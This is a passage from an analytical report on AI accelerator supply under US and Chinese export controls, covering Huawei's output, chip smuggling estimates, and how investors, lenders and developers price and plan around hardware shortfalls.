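A few chips avoid part of the shared supply chain. Cerebras, an American company that signed a contract with OpenAI in January 2026, puts memory on the same silicon as its processors, so its chips need no HBM, but TSMC still makes them. Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX also keeps data on the die, and Samsung makes it, so it needs neither TSMC nor HBM. But the LPX only runs trained models, and Nvidia designed it to work alongside its Rubin accelerators.

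A developer that wants a second foundry for the same chip has to pay for two physical designs. Tesla is doing this with AI5, a chip for its cars and robots. Elon Musk said in November 2025 that TSMC and Samsung would make slightly different versions, and that Tesla wanted its software to run identically on both. OpenAI or Google could do the same with a training chip, but both versions would still need high-bandwidth memory from the same three makers.

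## How Chinese developers plan when leading chips are restricted

Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba can't lawfully buy Nvidia's newest accelerators, so they have to plan around the chips they can still get. This is substitution under denial, in which a government blocks access to a product and the buyer replaces it with one it would otherwise have turned down. Anthropic, by contrast, can choose between Nvidia's chips and Google's by comparing price and delivery date.

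Chip restrictions are harder to plan for than an ordinary change of supplier because the rules can change for both the restricted chip and its replacement. The H20, which many developers had bought as a replacement, needed a licence from April 2025. The H200 became legal to sell in China in early 2026, when some companies had already spent months moving their software to Huawei's chips. Chinese developers therefore buy both Chinese chips and the American chips that are still legal, and at the same time rent data centres abroad and try to use less computing for each model.

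### American chips that both governments must approve

The H200 is the most powerful Nvidia accelerator that a Chinese company can get a US licence for. By May 2026 the United States had approved sales to ten Chinese firms, including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company may buy up to 100,000 chips, and that most of them must stay outside mainland China.

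The Chinese government has since been the main obstacle. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Chinese customs had told agents Nvidia's H200 was not permitted. In July, officials told several developers that they could buy limited numbers for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total. Analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency. Li (2026) found in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that deliveries were still negligible in July.

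By November several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That is nearly five times as many chips as DeepSeek used to train V3. About 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's approval to import them. Hong Kong lacks the power to run them there, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. At 700 watts each, the chips alone would draw 420 megawatts.

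The figure of 600,000 chips comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Even at $20,000 each, the chips would be worth $12 billion, but in August Nvidia put its H200 shipments to China at less than 1% of a quarter's data-centre revenue, or about $1 billion at most. Most of the stock may have arrived later, or the count may be too high. Either way, H200s are scarce on the mainland. By the end of October, sellers in the unofficial market were asking more than 6 million yuan (nearly $900,000) for a server with eight of them, about three times the price a year earlier.

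Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a card for professional workstations, avoids the US licence requirement. Chinese companies want it mainly for inference (running finished models). BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reports that the three companies ordered more than 3 million cards at about $11,400 each, and that total Chinese orders exceeded 6 million. One source said Nvidia could make at most 3 million for the whole world in 2027.

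Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026) describes buyers who expected to receive about 1% of the cards they ordered within four months. One large buyer projected total deliveries of 700,000 cards by the end of 2027. Nvidia would rather use its share of TSMC's capacity for more profitable chips, so a Chinese company that avoids the licence requirement by buying these cards still faces a shortage. The orders also probably exaggerate demand. If Nvidia tells its partners to expect 5% to 10% of what they request, a company that needs 50,000 cards has a reason to order 500,000.

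### What Beijing wants from the limits

If Chinese companies could buy all the Nvidia H200s they wanted, Huawei would lose customers whose orders pay for its next chips and whose engineers find faults in its software. The Chinese government has protected those orders for more than a year. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia card for the Chinese market. Two months later, Reuters reported that new state-funded data centres could use only Chinese AI chips.

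The limited H200 approvals follow the same policy. Officials want companies to save the American chips for training and to use Chinese processors for inference, where they can more easily replace American ones. A developer that complies has to maintain software for both kinds of chip.

Beijing may soon also restrict what these companies send abroad. On October 16, 2026, the Ministry of Commerce proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas, but not letting foreigners use it through a website or app. The draft also exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the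 listed technologies in advance, according to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy.

A Chinese company that rents computers abroad, for example in a Malaysian data centre, has to copy its model's weights there to serve customers from them. The company might need Chinese permission to send the weights, and the data centre's owner might need an American licence for the chips.

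On November 17, 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce promised countermeasures if the United States went ahead with its November rule on remote access to advanced chips, but also asked for talks (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" the same day (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). Neither ministry named a specific measure. Stanciuc (2026), in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, notes that Xi and Trump were due to meet within days, which gave both governments a reason to avoid committing themselves. China already has one measure available, because its suspended controls on rare earths and battery technology return on January 10 unless it extends the suspension again.

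### Huawei's output and performance

Huawei makes more AI accelerators than any other Chinese company. IDC counted about 812,000 shipped in 2025, roughly half of the total for Chinese companies. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to produce up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026, but Huawei doesn't publish its actual output. In December, Bloomberg reported that Cambricon, a smaller rival, planned to make 500,000 accelerators.

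Huawei's current top model is the Ascend 950DT. According to the specifications Huawei announced in 2025, it performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 8,000, and has a memory bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes a second. That is half the H200's computing power but 83% of its memory bandwidth, so the 950DT is better suited to inference than to training. It has about 6% of the computing power of Nvidia's Rubin.

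DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Together they would have the computing power of about 81,000 H200s, or 9,100 Rubins.

The same arithmetic shows how much computing power Beijing gives up by holding back the H200s. If each of Huawei's 1.6 million dies were as powerful as a whole 950DT, which is a generous assumption, Huawei's planned output for 2026 would match about 810,000 H200s. If there really are 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, they have about three-quarters of that computing power.

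The training version of Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960, will arrive three quarters early, around the start of 2027 instead of late that year, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). If each generation doubles the computing power of the last, as planned, the 960 would roughly equal Nvidia's H200, which began shipping in 2024, and the 970, planned for 2028, would still fall short of Nvidia's Blackwell.

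Huawei is compensating for its less powerful chips by connecting more of them. It says its network will soon link up to 100,000 chips, and Charlie Chan, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, thinks such system designs are narrowing the effective gap with Nvidia. But it takes 1,260 of Huawei's 950DT chips to match the computing power of one rack of 72 Nvidia Rubin chips. The extra chips take up more space, use more electricity and need far more network connections, each of which can fail during a training run.

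Chinese chips are taking over the domestic market. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, expected the two companies to dominate it, and analysts forecast that Chinese makers together will supply 90% of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Huawei executive Eric Xu says Ascend chips already outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Market share is weak evidence of quality when two governments keep the main competitor out. Stronger evidence is that Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 60% and still can't meet demand. Huawei is also limiting sales abroad to supply customers at home, as Компьютерное Обозрение's *Huawei заявила про дефіцит AI-чипів та прискорення випуску нових поколінь* (2026) reports.

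Foreign buyers also face a legal risk. In May 2025 BIS warned that using certain Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate US export law, because Huawei had probably relied on American technology to make them. Chinese developers mostly ignore this warning, but a Malaysian bank or telecoms company with American suppliers might heed it.

### Memory, machines, yield and software

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) may be the tightest limit on Huawei's production. According to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026), Chinese chipmakers can't import the latest HBM, and no Chinese company makes it in volume yet. Huawei says it designed the memory in its 950 chips itself but hasn't named the manufacturer, so outsiders can't work out how many 950DTs it can build.

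SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in September 2025 that CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, might produce 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's older 910C accelerators. High prices for ordinary DRAM probably make the problem worse, because CXMT can earn record profits without mastering HBM.

The logic dies are difficult to make for a different reason. The best chip factories print their finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines for this, and it has never been allowed to ship them to China. SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes Huawei's dies, uses older machines and has to expose some layers several times, and each extra step can ruin more dies. If each critical step ruins 1% of the remaining dies, 67% are usable after 40 steps but only 55% after 60.

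Actual yields have been lower than that. The Financial Times put Huawei's at about 40% in early 2025, up from 20% a year earlier, and Bloomberg put Cambricon's at about 20% in December 2025. Low yields are expensive, but raising them increases output without new machines. Going from 20% to 40% doubles the number of working chips from the same wafers.

Software limits how useful the finished chips are. Most Chinese developers wrote their training code for Nvidia's CUDA, and Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is younger and has fewer users to find its faults. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips, run into persistent technical problems, and gone back to Nvidia chips for training while keeping Ascend for inference. The problems helped delay the model, which DeepSeek had meant to release that May.

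Most leading Chinese developers still train largely on Nvidia chips and use more Chinese chips to run the finished models, according to Bloomberg's reporting in The Straits Times. DeepSeek adapted its V4 model, released as a preview in April 2026, to run on Huawei's chips. One exception is Zhipu, a Beijing developer on the US Entity List, which said in January 2026 that it had trained its image generator GLM-Image entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. This shows that Ascend chips can complete a serious training run, but an image generator needs much less computing than a leading language model.

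### Renting abroad

Renting lets a Chinese developer use Nvidia's newest chips without importing them. Garcia Herrero puts the Chinese share of data-centre capacity in four Southeast Asian countries at 32% or more. This is the best available measure of this route, though not all of that capacity is for AI. Rental prices are mostly secret, but DeepSeek used a price of $2 per chip-hour when it estimated that V3's final training run cost $5.6 million.

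The November 2026 rule makes the route much less dependable. Without a licence, a site can supply Chinese companies with at most 12 million TPP, so a developer would need 107 separate sites to match the data centre that DeepSeek is planning in Inner Mongolia. The developer couldn't train one model across those sites, because BIS adds up the computing power of linked sites, but it could still use small sites to serve customers.

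Larger sites need a licence, and the supplier has to apply for it, not the Chinese tenant. The tenant therefore depends on a company that may prefer other customers, especially since Nvidia wants its cloud customers to earn most of their revenue outside China. An executive quoted by Udinmwen said this condition would "definitely hurt business". Data centres in the United States are a legal alternative for now, but Congress could end that by passing the Remote Access Security Act.

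### Getting more from less computing

Chinese developers can make their models more efficient without needing an export licence. DeepSeek's V3 is the best-known example. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it contains many small networks and uses only a few of them for each word. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion at a time, so it needs roughly a twentieth of the arithmetic of a model of the same size that used all its weights. DeepSeek also saved time by doing much of the training with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones.

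These methods reduce the need for arithmetic more than the need for memory. The system must still store all 671 billion weights, which take up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each, or the memory of five 950DTs. This tradeoff suits Chinese chips fairly well when memory is available, because they are weaker in arithmetic than in bandwidth, but it also makes the HBM shortage matter more.

Efficient methods can make cheaper chips practical too. Ant Group, the Chinese payments company, reported in 2025 that training on a trillion tokens (pieces of text) cost about 6.35 million yuan with high-end chips and 5.1 million with weaker chips and better software. The saving was only 20%, but the result suggests a company can train a large model without its preferred chips. Any advantage this gives Chinese developers over American rivals may not last, because DeepSeek and Ant publish much of their work and anyone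 can copy it.

Distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs, also reduces the computing power needed. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The technique is common and not itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict its use by competitors. Chinese officials have defended it as standard practice, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had caught up as far as they had, but two people who know the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

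### How many restricted chips reach China anyway

Estimates of how many restricted chips are diverted to China vary widely. SemiAnalysis says its data show more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China. At two kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, that would be about 750,000 chips. Bloomberg described the smuggling of Nvidia's best chips in September 2026 as modest. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000.

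Nanos and colleagues support the SemiAnalysis estimate with public trade statistics. China reports importing servers from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. Some of the mismatch is normal, because China records where a product was made and Taiwan records where it went first. The trade category also includes ordinary, unrestricted servers. But the servers China recorded from Malaysia and Indonesia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, which is far too high for ordinary servers.

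Expensive memory can't explain those values, because two terabytes of DRAM in a server would cost about $49,000 at the September 2026 contract price. The statistics are therefore good evidence that many AI servers reached China, though they can't show what was inside any particular machine.

The trade statistics account for only part of the 1.5 gigawatts. SemiAnalysis finds at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026, which would buy 27,500 servers at $400,000 each. Those servers would contain 220,000 chips and draw about 440 megawatts. The other 70% of the capacity would have to come from earlier years or from trade that the statistics miss, and readers have to trust the firm's private data for that part.

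Market prices show that the supply reaching China falls well short of demand. In October, sellers there were asking more than 20 million yuan (nearly $3 million) for a server with Blackwell chips, about seven times the average value in the trade data.

In May 2025, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting its AI chips, but on December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He gave no total. He also denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted chips or broken export rules, and said it had found no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled any (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). The Justice Department is still investigating.

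If SemiAnalysis is right, diversion has given China nearly as many chips as Huawei shipped in 2025, and most of the diverted chips are more powerful than Huawei's. Some have gone to the users that export controls are most meant to exclude. Leong (2026), in *NVIDIA H200 AI Chips Slipped Past US Bans Into Chinese Military University*, reports that procurement records show a university with close ties to military research acquired H200s.

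Diverted chips are hard to plan around because a developer can't enforce a delivery date or count on repairs, and the next enforcement action could end the supply. The country licence requirements of November 2026, a response to diversion, also burden lawful customers.

### What Chinese companies say about the shortage

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese publication Waves in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In November 2025, Tencent told investors it would spend less on equipment that year than planned because it couldn't get enough AI chips. In the same month, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company couldn't add servers fast enough to keep up with customers' orders.

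Companies may exaggerate chip shortages to excuse a late model or to persuade Beijing to approve more imports. Tencent's statement is more credible than most because it came with lower spending that investors could check, and because the company had nothing to gain by disappointing them.

The shortage seems to affect research more than existing products. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts of it to research on the next generation. He put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American laboratories within three to five years at 20% or less.

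When DeepSeek released the V4 preview, it told customers that a shortage of high-end computing severely limited how many requests the larger version could handle. It expected to cut that version's price sharply once systems using Huawei's Ascend 950 chips shipped in volume in the second half of the year. But by September, Huawei had raised the price of the 950DT.

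## How investors and lenders price the exposure

Most developers and data-centre operators need outside investors to pay for their hardware, although DeepSeek's founder has said that money was never the company's problem. Investors can allow for a possible ban or shortage by lowering their income forecasts for a project, demanding a higher return, or writing contract terms that shift the loss to someone else.

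### From a probability to a price

Suppose a data centre will earn $100 million a year for ten years. At a discount rate (the yearly return an investor requires) of 10%, that income is worth about $614 million today. If there is also a 5% chance each year of a rule that ends the income for good, expected income falls to $95 million in the first year, about $90 million in the second, and so on, and the value today drops to $487 million.

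The investor would get the same answer by leaving the income at $100 million and raising the discount rate to about 15.8%. Lowering the income and raising the rate counts the risk twice and gives a value of only $394 million. Using a higher rate with the lower income makes sense only if the loss would probably come when the investor's other holdings were falling too.

A lender can't earn more than the agreed interest, however well the project does, so it has to charge for the risk in advance. The extra spread, or additional interest, that it needs to break even is roughly

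*extra spread* ≈ *p* × *L*

where *p* is the yearly probability of a loss and *L* is the share of the loan lost. If *p* is 5% and *L* is 60%, the extra spread is three percentage points. On a $100 million loan, the bank collects an extra $3 million a year to cover a 5% chance of losing $60 million. The exact figure is about 3.2 points if the safe interest rate is 5%, because the bank also loses interest when a loan fails.

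The formula is less useful when the risk is large. If *p* were 50%, the extra spread would be 30 percentage points, which few data centres could pay. Charging it would cause some of the defaults it was meant to cover. Lenders are then more likely to stop lending or change the terms, as they did in Southeast Asia after the November 2026 rule.

Manoj Purush of Reed Smith told Reuters that lenders may now require borrowers to show a US licence before drawing money to buy chips, according to AsiaOne. In the example, suppose four-fifths of the 5% risk is the chance that the licence never arrives. Under this requirement, the bank would not have lent the money for the chips in that case, so *p* falls to 1% and the extra spread to 0.6 points. The borrower would still lose whatever it had spent on land and power. Purush expects operators to protect themselves by asking customers to identify who will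 use the computing power and to report changes of ownership.

### Losses that diversification can and can't reduce

An investor can reduce some of the risk by owning shares in several companies. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Nvidia CEO exit rattles AI trade* (2026) reports that Nvidia's shares fell on November 12, 2026, the day it announced Jensen Huang's resignation, while those of two rivals rose. But all three fell four days later, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks tank as AI sell-off deepens ahead of Nvidia earnings* (2026).

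| Share | November 12 | November 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −4.3% | −4.1% |
| AMD | +5.9% | −5.6% |
| Broadcom | +5.5% | −3.9% |
| Equal amounts of all three | +2.4% | −4.5% |

Export controls fall partly into the first category, because they move sales from some companies to others. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *The unintended effects of U.S. export controls on the semiconductor supply chain*, found that US chip exports fell significantly after controls on China, while exports of chipmaking equipment from the European Union, Japan and Singapore rose. A fund that owned companies in both groups would have lost less than one that owned only American exporters. But Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli (2025), in *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, found that controls on individual Chinese customers could affect even broadly diversified US mutual funds.

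An interruption in Taiwan would be much harder to diversify away. TSMC makes chips for Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Google, so owning shares in all four gives little protection. Intel and Samsung might gain orders from a factory accident at TSMC, but a blockade would also damage the wider economy in which they sell. If there is a 1% chance each year of an interruption that cuts the value of AI shares by 60%, investors need an extra return of 0.6 percentage points a year to break even. They should want more, because the loss would come when many of their other investments were losing value.

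### What happened to American suppliers

The most detailed evidence on share prices comes from a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study by Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), *Securing Technological Leadership?*. They collected the dates on which BIS added Chinese organisations to the Entity List or two similar lists, then used a database of business relationships to find the American companies that supplied them. Their share-price sample covers 250 events and 156 American suppliers from 2010 to 2022.

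Share prices move for many reasons, so the researchers had to estimate how each supplier's shares would have moved without the listing. They measured how the shares moved with the market and with other broad factors, such as company size, between 150 and 50 days before the announcement. They used this to predict returns from 10 days before the announcement to 20 days after. The difference between actual and predicted returns is called the abnormal return.

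On average, the suppliers' shares did 2.5% worse than predicted, and most of the fall came within a few days of the announcement. That is a loss of $857 million for the average supplier and about $130 billion across all 156 suppliers, though these figures are only a rough guide to what any one company lost.

The researchers also compared affected suppliers with other exporters to China of similar size in the same industry. In the three years after a listing, the suppliers did not replace the lost customers with new ones in the United States or friendly countries. They also ended 50% to 75% more relationships with unlisted Chinese customers, perhaps because they feared that those customers would resell the goods or be listed next. Revenue fell by 8.6% and operating profit by a quarter of its average level.

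Banks also responded by reducing their term loans to affected suppliers, charging higher spreads and lending for shorter periods. A shorter loan lets a bank reconsider sooner if the rules change again.

Other studies find similar losses. *The Impact of the Semiconductor Exports Bans to China*, by Tsai and Wang, reports negative abnormal returns for Taiwan's chip designers and manufacturers after US sanctions on Chinese semiconductors. In a preliminary study, *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* (2025), Liu, Ruan and Zheng found that American suppliers of listed Chinese companies lost value, but Chinese companies further up the supply chain gained.

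The mutual-fund research suggests that selling by fund managers explains part of the fall. They sold shares in exporters to China, including companies that the controls had not directly affected, and their portfolios became more concentrated. According to a revised version of *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, the affected suppliers' shares later recovered. The selling pressure may have faded, in which case the original fall was partly a mistake, or investors may have marked the shares down until they offered a higher return for the risk.

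### The days after the November 2026 rule

BIS released the November rule on a Sunday, and American shares fell sharply the next day. Reuters' *Wall Street slumps on AI jitters ahead of Nvidia results, Anthropic IPO* (2026) attributed the fall to Huang's resignation, and Xinhua's market report for that day does not mention the rule. Nvidia's shares also jumped when Huang returned, so their price movements are poor evidence of what the rule cost the company.

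The evidence from Asia is better. On the Tuesday, shares in YTL Power, a Malaysian company that works with Nvidia on AI infrastructure, fell by nearly 10%, as Latiff and Kok (2026) reported in *US AI chip curbs threaten Southeast Asia data centre boom, shares tumble*. Shares in AEM, a Singaporean chip-testing company, fell by only 2.9%. The Nasdaq had lost 2.5% the day before. Subtracting that as a crude estimate of the general sell-off leaves a fall of about seven points for YTL Power and almost nothing for AEM, as one would expect if investors were reacting to the new licence requirement.

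This is still much weaker evidence than an average over 250 events. Shares in several Japanese and Taiwanese makers of materials and parts fell by more than 5% that day, and it is hard to tell how much of the drop the rule caused.

Investors in private projects have also become more careful. Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, the centre of Malaysia's data-centre industry, told Mustaffa (2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*) that projects with many Chinese customers could struggle to get funding. A former manager of a Malaysian project thought that up to half of Southeast Asia's contracted future capacity "may not happen". That is one unnamed person's guess, and some operators had reserved far more electricity than they were sure to need.

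Banks as a whole could absorb a bad outcome. In a report cited by AsiaOne, the bank Natixis counts $48 billion of syndicated loans to Southeast Asian data centres since 2023, with $3.6 billion going to projects with Chinese owners and tenants. If all those projects failed and the lenders lost 60% of the money they had lent to them, the loss would be about $2.2 billion.

### The debt behind Anthropic's chips

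Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic got more than a gigawatt of Google TPUs without paying for them upfront. Investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a special-purpose company that exists only for this transaction. The company buys the TPU racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent covers the interest and principal. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the racks.

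Broadcom, which profits when Google deploys more TPUs, guarantees most of the debt.

| Debt | Amount | Interest | Order of repayment | Broadcom guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6.0 billion | 1 point above US Treasuries | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24.0 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Last | No |

B lenders earn 2.75 percentage points more than A2 lenders. If B lenders expected to lose everything in a default, then under the spread formula, that gap would imply an extra 2.75% chance of loss each year. Part of the gap compensates B lenders for being repaid last, so the guarantee is worth less than 2.75 points and saves at most $660 million a year in interest on the A2 debt.

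Suppose Anthropic stopped paying with the full $34.5 billion outstanding, and the racks sold for $25 billion. The A1 and A2 lenders would receive the $25 billion plus $5 billion from Broadcom, and the B lenders would get nothing. If the racks sold for $32 billion, Broadcom would pay nothing and the B lenders would recover $2 billion. Broadcom could take over the lease instead of selling the racks. Broadcom's reported maximum exposure is $29 billion.

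The buildings have separate loans. Five project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres for Fluidstack, a cloud company that will supply the space to Anthropic. Google has agreed to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. At one site, Lake Mariner, Google can pay the missing rent and take over the lease, or make a payment towards the debt. Lenders there still charge 7.75%, probably in part because Google's support starts only when the lease does and so doesn't cover construction. The developer, TeraWulf, has promised to fund the work needed to finish the buildings.

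| What goes wrong | Who loses first | Who may lose next |
|---|---|---|
| The chips are late | Anthropic, which lacks the computing power | Fluidstack, which may owe rent on a building without chips |
| The building is late | The developer, which gets no rent | The building's lenders, if the developer runs out of money |
| The chips are obsolete | Anthropic, which still owes rent on them | Broadcom and the B lenders, if Anthropic stops paying |
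| A rule bars the chips from a site abroad | The operator, which has paid for the site | Its lenders, if they released money before the licence arrived |

Late delivery does little harm to the lenders financing the chips, because they release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive. Obsolescence hurts them only if Anthropic defaults, but the two could easily happen together. Anthropic is most likely to default if demand for AI falls, which would also lower the price of used racks. Broadcom and Google would then be selling fewer chips just as lenders called on their guarantees.

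A halt at TSMC would make racks already installed in data centres more valuable as collateral, because nobody could buy new accelerators. This would partly protect lenders with a claim on those racks, but not lenders to a half-finished data centre, because its chips might never arrive.

Nvidia also helps some of its customers borrow by offering guarantees, promising to rent computing power, and supporting the resale value of its chips, according to AsiaOne. If a rule barred its chips from a site whose loan it had guaranteed, Nvidia could lose the sale and also have to pay the lender.

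### What companies tell investors about the risk

US law requires a company that sells shares to the public to describe the main factors that make the investment risky, but not to estimate how likely each one is or how much it would cost. Most prospectuses contain long lists of risks because a company may be sued for leaving one out and loses very little by including too many.

Anthropic's prospectus warns that the company's chip suppliers all depend on TSMC and a few memory makers, which should change an investor's calculation. To price the risk of a conflict between China and Taiwan, the investor would still have to estimate how likely a conflict is and how large the loss would be.

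The prospectus gave less detail on how much Anthropic could owe in such a conflict. The October filing left out the total of Anthropic's commitments and the names of some suppliers, so an investor could not fully check how much the company owed or how much of the promised capacity came from the same sources.

In its annual report of February 2025, Nvidia warned that new export controls could shut it out of all or part of the Chinese market. It reported sales of about $17 billion to China in the previous year, or 13% of its revenue, but did not say how many H20s it had in stock. Investors therefore knew about the danger but could not have calculated the H20 charge that Nvidia announced less than two months later. Nvidia's shares fell by about 7% the day after the announcement.

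Sales by country, purchase commitments and cancellation terms are therefore more useful to an investor than the warnings that accompany them. A company's forecast can be even more useful if the company, like Nvidia, makes clear whether the forecast includes sales that a government could block.

### Do markets underprice the exposure?

Some lenders seem to have paid little attention to the risk before November 2026. That September, banks increased a loan to ByteDance, a large user of rented computing power in Southeast Asia, from $20 billion to $29.6 billion at a lower price (Dina, 2026, *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia's second-biggest loan this year*). In the same month, banks signed the loan to Zankore in Indonesia that later stalled.

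The ByteDance loan is weaker evidence than it looks, because ByteDance can repay it from advertising and other income even if it loses access to some data centres. Zankore depends much more on one set of chips, so its lenders had more reason to worry about a future rule. They may still have judged the risk sensibly, since unlikely events sometimes happen.

In the export-control study, suppliers' operating profit fell by about 25%, while their shares fell by only 2.5%. This would be a stronger argument for underpricing if the damage were permanent, but the suppliers did not significantly cut their investment, which suggests that they expected to recover. If a share costs 20 times a company's yearly profit, losing a quarter of that profit for three years removes 0.75 of a year's profit, or just under 4% of the share price, which is fairly close to the actual fall of 2.5%.

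A company's shares can fall on the day a new control is announced even if investors had priced the risk correctly. Suppose the control would reduce the company's value by 4%, and investors think it has a 40% chance of happening. The shares should already be 1.6% lower, and they should fall by about another 2.4% when the government announces the control. An event study measures only the second fall. To show that investors underprice the risk, researchers would have to find that exposed shares did worse than others over many years, including years without new controls. The later recovery of suppliers' shares is evidence against underpricing.

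The International Monetary Fund (IMF) found that investors price political risk into shares and options "to some extent". Converse and Mallucci (2025), in *Geopolitical Risk*, found that international bond funds make lasting cuts to their holdings in countries where that risk rises, especially in emerging markets. Markets therefore probably don't ignore the exposure, but these findings don't show that they price it correctly.

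Underpricing is most plausible for Taiwan, where investors have no past interruption of this size to learn from. A common formula values a share at next year's payout divided by the difference between the required return and the growth rate. Suppose that difference is 4% without any Taiwan risk, and that an interruption would halve the company's value. An investor who puts the yearly chance of an interruption at 1% adds 0.5 percentage points to the difference and would pay about 22 times next year's payout. An investor who puts it at 3% adds 1.5 points and would pay about 18 times, or 18% less. The Nasdaq fell by more than 10% between October 6 and November 16, 2026, without any interruption in Taiwan. With price swings that large, nobody can tell from AI share prices which probability investors are using.

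## How a hardware shortfall becomes a delay in AI progress

Investors measure a chip shortage in lost money, but a developer also needs to know how long the shortage will delay its next model. The delay depends on whether the missing chips arrive late, never arrive, or stay scarce long enough to slow the growth of the developer's computing power for years.

### Late chips, missing chips and slower growth

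Suppose a developer starts with one unit of computing power, or compute, and plans to multiply it by five each year. After one year, one of three problems occurs. In the first case, no chips arrive for six months, and then all the delayed chips arrive at once. In the second, the developer has half of its planned compute from then on. In the third, it loses nothing at first, but its compute grows only 2.5-fold a year from then on.

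| Years from the start | Planned | Chips six months late | Half lost for good | Slower growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 1.5, just before the late chips arrive | 11 | 5 | 5.6 | 7.9 |
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 125 | 125 | 62.5 | 31 |
| 4 | 625 | 625 | 312.5 | 78 |

After two years, a developer that lost half its compute and one whose compute is growing more slowly both have 12.5 units. The plan was to reach 125 units after three years. Late chips don't change that date, but losing half the compute delays it by about five months, and slower growth delays it by 18 months. For 625 units, the delay from losing half is still about five months, but the delay from slower growth increases to 27 months.

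A developer can catch up after a chip delay only if the chips have been made. The H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong could reach Chinese data centres soon after Beijing let them in. If an earthquake stopped production at TSMC for six months, those months' chips would not be made, and factories already running at full capacity could not make up the difference, so buyers would stay about six months behind.

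AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* considers the same problem for a rule that restricts training. Rapid progress follows only if the rule ends suddenly and developers can catch up to where they would have been without it. Even a developer that recovers all its compute has missed the experiments it would have run while the rule was in force.

### Converting lost compute into months

If compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, the planned amount after *t* years is *g*^*t*. A developer left with a fraction *f* of its plan reaches that amount *d* years late, when *f* × *g*^(*t*+*d*) = *g*^*t*. Solving for *d* gives

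*d* = ln(1/*f*) / ln(*g*)

The date *t* drops out, so every later milestone slips by the same amount. If *g* is 4.5, losing half of the compute delays each milestone by 0.46 years, or about five and a half months. Losing 90% delays each one by only 1.53 years, because it amounts to about 3.3 halvings and each halving adds the same five and a half months.

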